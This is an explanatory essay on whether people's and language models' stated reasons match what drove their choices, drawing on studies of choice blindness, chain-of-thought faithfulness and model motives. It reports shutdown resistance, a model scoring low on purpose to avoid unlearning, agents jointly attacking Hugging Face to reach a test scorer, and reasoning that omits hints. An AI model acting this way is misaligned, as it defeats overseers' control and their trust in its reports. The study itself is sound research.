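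The interviews probably help people remember, which is useful in itself. *Refining our understanding of choice* (2015) discusses the view that people confabulate to fill gaps in memory. On that view, someone who clearly remembers what he chose, and what he noticed about it, has less to fill in. Warning people does not seem to be enough, since Vogel found in a doctoral thesis on choice blindness that people told to look for false feedback about their choices still missed it. The strength of the preference may also matter. According to the full title of *People confabulate with high confidence*, people do this when only "weak internal variables" support their decisions, and a preference between two strangers' faces may be that weak.

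### Several questions in one "why"

Some inaccurate answers are accurate answers to a different question. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld noticed this while studying why people buy things. *The Art of Asking WHY in Marketing Research* (Lazarsfeld, 1935) distinguishes the qualities of a product, the influences that lead someone to it, and the buyer's own wants. Three people might explain why they bought the same tea by saying "it's strong", "my sister recommended it" and "I needed something to wake me up". Each has answered one part of the question, and all three answers might be true of each buyer. A researcher would therefore be wrong to conclude from these answers that only a third of the buyers were influenced by recommendations.

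According to *The art of asking why*, what matters to the person answering a question in ordinary conversation will probably matter to the person asking it too. A market researcher can't count on this, because he wants to know every influence of a certain kind on the purchase, including those the buyer finds too dull to mention.

Lazarsfeld proposed three principles for asking people why they acted. The principle of specification is to decide which part of the "why" to ask about. "Why did you reject her?" could mean why the manager rejected the applicant instead of putting her on a reserve list, why he rejected her and not someone with a similar record, or why he decided that evening instead of waiting. The principle of division is to split the question to fit how the person came to act. The colleague might ask separately what the manager noticed in the file, what he wanted from a recruit,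 and whether anyone had spoken to him about the applicant. The principle of tacit assumption is to check what each side takes for granted. If the manager says "experience" and means managing people, but the colleague thinks he means years in the trade, she may check the wrong part of the file and conclude that he lied.

These principles grew into a survey method. The encyclopedia article *Reason Analysis* describes it as a way to explain what causes individuals' actions, and researchers have used it to study how people vote, choose an occupation or come to divorce. They draw up an accounting scheme, which is a list of the kinds of factor that might have mattered, and ask each person about all of them. People are then less likely to leave out a cause because it seemed too obvious to mention.

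But asking about a factor also suggests it, which Ericsson and Simon warned against. The colleague can limit the problem by first asking the manager for everything he remembers about reading the file, and only then asking about the parts he left out. Even so, no accounting scheme will get him to report an influence he never noticed.

### When explaining changes the judgment

Asking people to analyze their reasons can change what they think. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who only rated them. In a second study, the researchers compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. Some of these students analyzed their reasons, and others rated every feature of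 every course.

According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the researchers suggested that students who analyzed their reasons focused on noticeable features that didn't really matter. Texture, for instance, may be easier to describe than whatever makes a jam taste good. Someone who writes "lumpy" may then talk himself into disliking a jam he had enjoyed.

Agreement with experts tests people's taste, not how accurately they report their reasons. Once a student had written that the jam was lumpy, he may have disliked it for exactly that reason. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also grant that a changed attitude might be better informed, though they argue that the change can have bad consequences. The manager may likewise give his colleague an accurate account of a judgment he formed while explaining himself. If he rereads the file to answer her question, he may become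 more convinced that the applicant was inexperienced than he was when he rejected the application.

The effect would be different if the company required managers to write down a reason *before* deciding. They might then base their decisions on what they had written, much as the people who had to give reasons for their moves solved the puzzle differently. Their reasons would be more accurate because the rule had changed how they decided. But they might also start to give experience too much weight if it is easier to write about than reliability.

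### Asking people who would rather not say

Better memory won't help if the manager knows he rejected the applicant for her age and is determined to hide it. Survey researchers can estimate how common such a motive is without asking anyone to admit to it. In a list experiment, for example, people say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones.

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 managers who have each recently rejected an older applicant. Half, chosen at random, see four possible reasons: a short work history, a careless letter, a high salary demand and a poor reference. The others see the same list plus "the applicant's age". Each manager reports only how many of the reasons played a part. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the extra 0.3 must come from the added reason, so about 30% of the managers counted age against the applicant. If only 5% admit this when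 asked directly, another 25% or so are probably hiding it.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual answers vary by about one item around the average, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 42%. A manager who counted all five reasons against the applicant would also reveal that age was one of them by answering "five", so he might say "four" instead. Researchers therefore try to choose items so that few people would accept all of them. They also have to assume that seeing age on the list doesn't change how people answer about the other items.

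The colleague can't use a list experiment to find out about one manager. It also wouldn't detect managers who were influenced by age without knowing it, because they would honestly leave age out of their count. It can therefore help to distinguish managers who hide the influence of age from those who are unaware of it. If matched applications showed that applicants lost interviews because of their age, but managers didn't report considering age either when asked directly or in a list experiment, then most of them probably didn't know it had influenced them.

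### Conditions that affect accuracy

| Condition | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The choice depends on explicit, harmless features** | Raises accuracy about how much each feature counted | In Morris and colleagues' studies, reported and actual weights had average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86, and people did better than observers |
| **People voice their thoughts during the task** | Raises accuracy about what they were attending to, but may leave out motives | Ericsson and Simon's review, including an experiment in which people followed the rule they had just stated on all but 11 of 34,408 trials |
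| **The task has become automatic** | Lowers accuracy about intermediate steps | Ericsson and Simon's review found that practiced people report fewer of these steps |
| **An interviewer guides people back to one particular choice** | Probably improves memory of what they chose, and may improve their account of how | Petitmengin and colleagues' participants detected 80% of swaps after an interview and 33% without one, or 32% and 10% on seeing the photograph, but the interviewer knew about the swaps |
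| **The preference was weak** | Lowers accuracy without lowering confidence | *People confabulate with high confidence* |
| **The question mixes several meanings of "why"** | Makes true answers incomplete or easy to misunderstand | Lazarsfeld's analysis of interviews about purchases, which is an argument and not an experimental test |
| **People analyze their reasons before judging** | Can change the judgment, so that the reasons fit the new one better than the old | Wilson and Schooler's students agreed less with experts about jams |
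| **People know their motive but are ashamed of it** | Lowers the accuracy of direct answers, while a list experiment can estimate how common the motive is | The reasoning behind the method, which works only if people count honestly |

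## Can an AI system have motives?

Suppose the company has a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, read the applications instead of the manager. Given the same file, the model writes "Reject: not enough experience." If the colleague asks why, it will produce an answer. But while the manager had a motive, even if he was wrong about what it was, it isn't obvious that the model had one for its answer to be right or wrong about.

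### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens (words or pieces of words). Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. After "Reject: not enough", for instance, "experience" might have a probability of 80% and "training" 10%. Because the choice is usually partly random, the same file can lead to different answers, so researchers run a test many times and report how often each result occurred.

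The calculation depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which nobody sets by hand. Developers first have the model predict the next token in an enormous amount of mostly human writing, while an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. At this stage the model continues any text in a likely way, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure makes high-scoring attempts more probable.

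Many recent models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the applicant, it might read "Eight months in the last job. The post needs two years. Reject." Each new token depends on the text before it, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, as jotting down figures can help someone do a sum. Researchers have tested whether this text, which looks like a manager thinking aloud, matches what drove the answer.

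### Three answers to "Why did it reject her?"

One engineer might say that the model learned from past hiring decisions in which older applicants did badly. Another might say that certain numbers inside the model, calculated from her date of birth, raised the probability of "Reject". The model's own answer was that she lacked experience. The engineers are describing its training and internal computation, whereas the model's answer is a consideration against hiring her. All three explanations could be true. Similarly, the manager's upbringing and brain state helped cause his decision, but neither was his reason for it.

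Only the lack of experience could be a motivating reason. Showing that a longer work history would have changed the model's answer doesn't prove that it was one, because the answer may also depend on the order of the pages in the file, much as the manager's may have depended on the late hour. People disagree about what else is needed for something in the file to count as a consideration for the model, and for the model to have an aim that makes that consideration relevant.

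### What a model's motive might be

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behavior. He would therefore look for an AI model's motives in the pattern of what it does. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and will notice a threat to its queen. Trying to calculate what its circuits will do would not help. In an earlier essay, Dennett described a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful prediction, although the program contained no explicit rule to that effect.

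On this view, the screening model wants experienced recruits if assuming so predicts how it handles unfamiliar files. It might ask for dates that are missing from a résumé, or discount an impressive job that lasted two weeks. The best argument for the view is that people attributed motives to one another on this sort of evidence long before anyone knew about neurons, so it would be odd to require more evidence for a machine. But two motives can predict the same conduct, as they did for the manager. An attributed motive should also predict more than a simpler description does. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm predicts no more than saying that it turns the heating on below 19 degrees.

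Others think that a motive is an internal representation of a goal that drives the model's behavior. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives a good reason to look inside the model. A model might behave well because it shares our values or because it has detected that it is being tested. Two such models could behave identically in every test and very differently afterwards, so we could not infer each one's motive from its past behavior. An internal goal would also provide the cause Davidson wanted, since it could determine which reason the model acted on.

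Researchers can sometimes find internal causes of this kind. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study which found that a pattern in the internal numbers of several models governed whether they refused harmful requests. When the researchers removed this pattern, the models stopped refusing, and their scores on general tests hardly changed. A goal would be harder to identify than a tendency to refuse, because a model that represents a goal doesn't necessarily have it. For example, a model that processes a novel about a miser has to represent the miser's wish for money somehow.

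Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem with probes, which are programs that search a model's internal numbers for signs of deception. The probes they tested often raised false alarms when a model was being openly sarcastic, or was translating or reciting someone else's lie. The probes had apparently learned to detect deception as a topic, or a style that goes with it, rather than an aim to deceive.

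A third view attributes the motive to a character that the model plays. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and his colleagues, argues that a model learns from human writing to continue the words of countless characters, and that later training makes it play a helpful assistant most of the time. The paper illustrates this with Twenty Questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model can also give consistent answers, but without ever settling on an object. If someone has it generate the last reply again, it may name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well. Similarly, the screening model might write a rejection that fits several motives, and produce one of them only when the colleague asks.

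The best argument for this view is that it explains why a model's behavior depends so much on how someone sets up the scenario. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. The models may have been reproducing the protectiveness people show in the training data. The researchers also suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like "AI solidarity". Any of these explanations would fit the behavior.

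Even if the assistant character that a model plays has a motive, the model itself may not. An actor playing Othello need not be jealous, but he has his own reasons for going on stage, while the model may have no reasons of its own for playing the assistant. Still, a model that sends out rejection letters while playing the assistant is really rejecting people. If it plays the same character in all its work, the character's motives may predict its conduct about as well as a manager's motives predict the manager's conduct.

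Sceptics think an AI system's behaviour has causes but no motives. According to Gupta and colleagues, Christopher Summerfield and others (2025) compared research on scheming AI systems with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on anecdotes and were too quick to credit the animals with human traits. *Stated values, revealed habits* recommends speaking of a model's habits instead of its preferences or values. Rewarding finished tasks in training can be enough to produce a habit of finishing them, much as someone may lock the front door every morning without thinking about burglars.

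The sceptics' best argument is that a motive should stay the same when only the question changes. A commenter makes this argument about a result in *Why did my model do that?*, a study of how to diagnose misbehavior in models. In a number-guessing game, the model Kimi K2 Thinking opened the file containing the answer. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when researchers asked about it in the same session, but never when they gave it a record of the session to judge from outside. The commenter thinks that describing the model as having motives starts to become less plausible here. But people also excuse in themselves what they condemn in others, and we don't conclude that they had no motive. The result is a better reason to distrust the model's judgment of itself than to deny that it had a motive.

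We can often distinguish an aim from a habit by putting an obstacle in the way. Someone with a goal looks for another route when the usual one is blocked, whereas habit alone gives them no reason to. A model that keeps finding new routes to the same result is therefore harder to describe without mentioning an aim, though we may still not know which aim it is.

### Three kinds of evidence

Gupta and colleagues list four possible causes of the same suspicious output. The model may be following an unclear instruction, playing a role, applying a rule of thumb that training rewarded (such as "finish the task"), or pursuing a real internal goal. *Model Incrimination* likewise warns that a worrying action may come from confusion. To keep researchers from claiming too much, Gupta and colleagues sort evidence into three levels by what it allows them to conclude.

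Behavioral evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular setting, counted by a stated method. For example, researchers might find that a model agrees with a user's false belief in 40% of conversations. Functional evidence shows what the behavior leads to, such as users becoming more confident in their mistakes. The effect has to appear consistently in realistic conditions, and if the effect is on people, researchers normally have to test it with people, not only with another AI system.

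Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why a model behaves as it does. To get this evidence, researchers have to change something and test rival explanations. The cause they find may be in the model's training, the wording of its instructions, or its internal workings.

The levels of evidence don't have to be established in order, since a study can identify a narrow cause of a behavior without showing that the behavior is harmful. Gupta and colleagues think that behavioral evidence can justify monitoring a model, and that functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting its use. But they would treat any claim about a model's intentions as unsupported without causal-mechanistic evidence. Some critics reply that demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco long after its harms were apparent. Gupta and colleagues answer that people can act on uncertain evidence without describing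 it as settled, which seems right.

Even causal-mechanistic evidence may identify a cause without revealing a motive. Researchers also need to know whether one aim keeps predicting what the model does when its incentives change. Gupta and colleagues count evidence of this as causal-mechanistic too, and it is the most important kind for identifying motives.

### Self-preservation or an unclear instruction?

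Palisade Research gave several models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the shutdown so that it could continue. It sometimes did so even when told to allow a shutdown, and other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same less often. A person who behaved like this might well be trying to save his life.

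In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar test to look for a simpler explanation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the versions they tested, each run 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. This was stricter than Palisade's method, which counted only successful interference as resistance.

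| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| **The instructions didn't mention a shutdown** | 7% |
| **They said that a shutdown message might come and that the model must comply** | 84% |
| **They said that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions** | 100% |
| **They also said that a newer model would replace this one, which would be wiped** | 100% |
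| **The original instructions, but the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers** | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also made no attempt to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also examined the chains of thought. In the version where 84% of runs complied, the model wrote in all of the other 16% that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

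"Self-preservation or an unclear instruction" pairs a motive with a cause. The rival motive to self-preservation is finishing the math. If the instructions left it unclear which order took priority, the model may have put the math first and avoided the shutdown to finish it. Likewise, a manager may refuse to go home at six because he still has a pile of applications on his desk, not because he likes being in the office.

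The last version of the test is the best evidence for this explanation. A model that valued staying on for its own sake should have resisted even after submitting its answers, but there was no resistance in 1,000 runs, so the true rate in that version is probably below about 0.3%. But obeying an order doesn't show that the model had no motive to disobey. A manager who dislikes older applicants may interview all of them if the company tells him to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for self-preservation is possible, and claim only that this test provides little evidence of one.

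Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not end it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Palisade's wording in their version of the test, it worked less well than theirs. They took this as further evidence of how much a model's behavior depends on small differences in wording.

Palisade's researchers replied that some of the models they tested still resisted even when told explicitly that the shutdown took precedence. They had also found more resistance when they moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the developer's, which models are supposed to give more weight. Ambiguity doesn't easily explain that increase. In a later experiment with a robot, Palisade again found that explicit instructions reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

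This is good evidence that unclear instructions are not the whole cause, but it isn't evidence of a wish to survive. Palisade's researchers say they never claimed it was. They attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks, which reinforcement learning could plausibly produce. So the two groups largely agree about the motive and disagree mainly about how reliably clear instructions prevent the behavior.

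Whether a model tries to stay on as a means or as an end matters in practice. If it avoids a shutdown only to finish a task, developers can remove the conflict by letting it finish or by telling it that the task matters less. If it wanted to stay on as an end, neither step would remove the motive. But staying on is useful for almost any task, so a model with no wish to survive could still resist shutdown in many situations.

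In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe a second case, from work that Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised. A document told models that if they scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, they would undergo "unlearning" instead of being released for use. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. It seemed to be protecting itself. But in its chain of thought, it often quoted a line about finding out whether it could be released, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya tried two rewrites of the materials that made the user's intention clearer, and low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2% of runs. For o3, they fell from 31.6% to none.

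*Why did my model do that?* reports that changing a model's instructions was the most effective method its researchers found for checking such explanations, but that it can be hard to know what a change affected. Both rewrites here have that problem. One labeled the warning as meant for developers and said models should ignore it. The other moved it to a list of changes at the bottom of the document, though with a note that the policy still applied. Both may have cleared up the confusion, but they may also have led the model to give the threat less weight. A better test would clarify what the user wanted and leave the threat where it was.

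### Inferring a motive from transcripts

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior and reasoning. They had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

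This was far too much for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. One looked for the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It found that 97 wanted information about the program that scored their test, or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other attempts. It also found an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66 transcripts, and a wish to help other agents in 21.

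At least 86 of the 100 must therefore have had both of the most common reasons, which raises Davidson's problem of which one they acted on. The analysis agent classified about 60% as motivated primarily by understanding or getting access to the scorer, and about 30% by finding solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues say that these motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and seem to have joined hoping to find something useful.

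The figure of 21 for helping others may also understate that motive's influence. An OpenAI researcher said agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they went along with other agents' requests. If cooperation had become routine, an agent might cooperate without writing down any reason, just as practiced people stop reporting the steps of a familiar task. Investigating this was outside the inquiry's agreed scope.

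Some transcripts do connect an agent's stated reasons with what it did. One agent described the attack as malicious in its chain of thought, concluded that it should stay out, and did not take part. Others recognized that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway. Their transcripts show that they had a reason not to take part, but not why that reason didn't stop them.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. The transcripts had gaps, and the investigators estimate that they captured a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of the same model. The analyzing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analyzing, which may have made the agents' reasons look better than they were. The investigators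 couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

They also couldn't question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they had to rely on the records it left. A commenter on the report complained that the team was far too small and its questions too narrow, since they excluded how the behavior had arisen in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyze their training data.

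With access to the main model, the investigators could have tested the motive they inferred by rerunning the situation in a sealed simulation and telling some agents at the start exactly how the scorer worked. If those agents had not joined the attack while the others still did, that would have been much better evidence that the original agents joined to learn about the scorer.

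## Do an AI system's stated reasons match what drove its answer?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to infer the agents' motives mostly from text the agents had written. The colleague is in a similar position when the screening model writes "Reject: not enough experience." She can read the chain of thought, if there is one, and she can ask the model to explain its answer. Either text is faithful to the extent that its reasons match the factors that drove the answer. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match how the model decided.

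### Before the answer and after it

Each new token depends on the text before it, so reasoning written before "Reject" can help produce that answer. The reasoning can include an intermediate result that the model would otherwise have to work out in a single step.

If a model answers "Reject" and then explains why, the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer. The model is now continuing a text that includes "Reject", so it is likely to give a good case for rejecting the applicant. If an engineer changed the word to "Interview" before asking why, the model might explain just as fluently why she deserved an interview, much as people explained their choice of a face they had turned down. An explanation given afterwards can still be correct, as a manager's explanation of a past decision can be.

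Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it may have favored that answer from the start and written reasoning that leads to it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning, and distinguishes it from reasoning whose steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem as a shortcut. Information in the prompt can affect the answer through the written reasoning, but it can also affect the answer directly, and a reader sees only the first route.

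### Adding a hint

In the standard test, researchers add something to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model mentions the addition. Suppose they ask a model 100 multiple-choice questions, then ask them again, each time adding that a professor favors an option the model did not choose the first time. If the model switches to the professor's option on 40 questions, and its reasoning mentions the professor on 10 of those, the disclosure rate is 25%.

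Psychologists used the same design when they taught people word pairs and asked why they had thought of "Tide". A model is easier to test this way than a person, because researchers can give it the same question with and without the hint, and no memory of the first attempt carries over to the second.

Some of the 40 answers might have changed anyway, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. The researchers could check this by adding an irrelevant sentence instead. If 8 answers then switched to the same options, about 8 of the original 40 changes probably had nothing to do with the professor. If all ten mentions came from the other 32, the disclosure rate would be 31%.

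In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the test to Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). They biased models' prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the sample questions so that the answers followed a pattern. The biases shifted the models' answers but went unmentioned in the chains of thought.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to two models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions. Anthropic's researchers also found that a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

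Young then tested 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and similar hints. In 10,276 cases, a written hint switched the model's answer to the wrong option that it suggested. Another AI model judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint openly, and found that it had in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not do reliably better. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

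| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation** | 650 | 35.5% |
| **A Stanford professor believed this option was right** | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| **Data attached to the question gave this option as the answer** | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| **The automatic grader expected this option** | 2,829 | 77.7% |
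| **Someone had broken into the answer key and found this option** | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were more open about using a stolen answer key than about deferring to a professor. A person who wanted to look good would probably admit the deference and hide the stolen key, so the omissions don't look like attempts to hide influences that would reflect badly on the model. Models may mention the key because it is an odd thing to find in an exam question, while agreeing with an expert is too ordinary to mention.

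Young found a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. He suggests that the results might differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

The choice of judge made a large difference even within his study. A second procedure first searched the reasoning for telltale words and counted any match as an acknowledgment. It found that models acknowledged the professor in 97.3% of cases, compared with 53.9% when the judge assessed whether the reasoning had depended on him. Many models evidently wrote something like "the professor suggests B, but let me work it out", and then worked their way to B, mentioning the professor without giving his opinion as a reason.

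Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it when they reply. But the prompt asked them only to choose an option, so a model that writes "B" with a line of chemistry may just be answering the question. To show suppression, researchers would need to ask the models directly what had influenced their answers. The gap is still a good reason for the colleague to insist on seeing the reasoning as well as the reply.

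The disclosure rate also leaves out the answers that didn't change, and without them we can't tell how strongly a mention of the professor indicates that he changed the answer. A model that cited him every time would score 100%, but its citations wouldn't help us identify the answers he changed. Suppose the model in the invented example also cites him as a reason in 3 of the 60 cases where he made no difference. It then cites him 13 times in all, and 10 of those citations are correct, so a citation should raise our probability that he changed the answer from 40% to 77%. A missing citation is much less informative. The model leaves him out in 87 cases, and he changed the answer in 30 of them, so the probability drops only to 34%.

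If the screening model behaved like this, the colleague should take it seriously when the model's stated reasons include an applicant's age, but she would learn very little about whether age mattered from reasons that leave it out.

### False reasons and incomplete ones

When a model's stated reasoning leaves out a hint that changed its answer, researchers commonly call the reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the reasoning may only be incomplete. A model's calculations involve billions of numbers, so an account a few sentences long has to leave most of them out, but what it includes may still be accurate.

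One study repeated the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought omitted the hint. It then tested whether that reasoning had affected the answers, in one test by replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the reasoning that omitted the hint had still affected the answer. But where only 20% changed, the other 80% of the chains of thought made no difference to the answer.

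Their most useful experiment measures how much a hint changes a model's answer through its written reasoning, and how much it changes the answer directly. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 10% when it sees the plain question followed by the reasoning it wrote for that question. The researchers keep the plain question but substitute the reasoning the model wrote when it had seen the hint, and B rises to 45%. The hint is no longer there, so the 35-point increase came through the reasoning. Statisticians call this the indirect effect. The researchers then add the hint but restore the original reasoning, and B rises from 10% to 30%. This 20-point increase bypassed the reasoning, and is called the direct effect.

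Zaman and Srivastava found that when the hint was a professor's opinion, it had an indirect effect in all three small models on every set of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This indirect effect was often about as large as the direct effect. When the hint was an answer key attached to the question, the direct effect was usually larger. That makes sense, because a model given the answer needs less reasoning to reach it.

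These results show that the omitted hint often worked by changing the reasoning, but not that the reasons themselves affected the answer. A chain of thought may end with "so the answer is B", and pasting that sentence after the question would make B more likely even if the argument before it had no effect. Removing the conclusion from the pasted text would better isolate the effect of the argument.

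Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models leave out the hint because they have to be selective. If so, they argued, a model should mention the hint in some other attempt. They generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. For one model given the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts.

This sounds better than it is. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts at any question, the chance that at least one of 16 will mention it is

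1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Someone who asks once would still get an explanation that doesn't mention the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention for two other kinds of hint. They take this as a sign that the measure distinguishes incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. But extra attempts would also do little if the model almost never mentioned those hints. At a rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only 1.6%.

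The AI judge that decided whether a hint was mentioned was also inaccurate. It caught only 31% of the real mentions, and 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The main findings held when the researchers kept only reasoning that contained no words from the hint.

Their distinction is good, but whether an omission makes an explanation false depends on what the explanation claims. Suppose an applicant's age makes the screening model write more harshly about a gap in her work history, and those harsh sentences then lead it to reject her. "There is an unexplained gap" is a true account of what the written reasoning relied on, but it is an incomplete list of causes, because a younger applicant with the same gap would have passed the screening. Critics of the stocking study used the same distinction to defend the shoppers.

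The model's account would be false if it added that her age had played no part. It would also be false if the date of birth had led directly to "Reject" and the reasoning had had no effect on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes such a case, where a misleading hint changes the answer but the reasoning stays almost the same. If a model writes the same argument with and without the hint and reaches different answers, the argument can't explain the difference.

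So the colleague may have no complaint about the model's honesty when it leaves out a cause. But she can't use its reasoning to rule out age discrimination, because that would require a complete list of what influenced it. A partial record may be enough for other purposes. Young describes an argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that chains of thought can help people catch misbehavior even when the text doesn't fully reflect the model's computation. For example, a model that writes "I'll copy the answer key" reveals its plan to cheat even if it leaves out other influences.

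### How a model adds 36 and 59

In the hint experiments, researchers know a cause of the model's answer because they planted it. In a few other cases, researchers have instead traced part of a model's computation and compared it with the model's own description of it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any working. The researchers found two paths running in parallel. One estimated roughly how large the sum should be, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

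Anthropic suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own internal method for doing sums. If so, its account of how it did the sum came from a common theory about how people add, and resembles the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson described.

Carrying the 1 does show that 95 is correct. Wittgenstein compared giving a reason with going back over a calculation, and by that standard the model gave a good reason. Its explanation was wrong only as a report of how it had reached 95. That error doesn't matter to a user who wants to check the sum, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know why the model gets some sums wrong.

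The result would probably be different if the model wrote out the steps before answering. Then "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" would be part of the text it used to calculate the sum, and it might really have used the school method. The example is therefore stronger evidence against explanations given afterwards than against written reasoning. It is also a single example, and the tracing method captures only part of what happens in the model.

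### Predicting the next answer

An explanation that leaves out a lot may still tell people what to expect. If the screening model says it rejected someone for too little experience, the colleague would expect it to invite a similar applicant with five more years. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, arguing that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior in similar cases.

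Mayne and colleagues took records from seven datasets, including records of patients who might have heart disease and employees who might leave their jobs. A model received one record, gave a yes-or-no answer and explained it. A second model, the predictor, received the record and the answer, and predicted how the first model would answer for another real person who differed in at most two features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, 18 models and five predictors.

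A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve. The researchers therefore divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 75% of the time without explanations and 83% with them, it has gained 8 of a possible 25 percentage points, so the normalized gain is 32%. The explanations have removed about a third of its errors, net of any new ones they caused. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the raw improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

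Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of only 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, a little under half of that.

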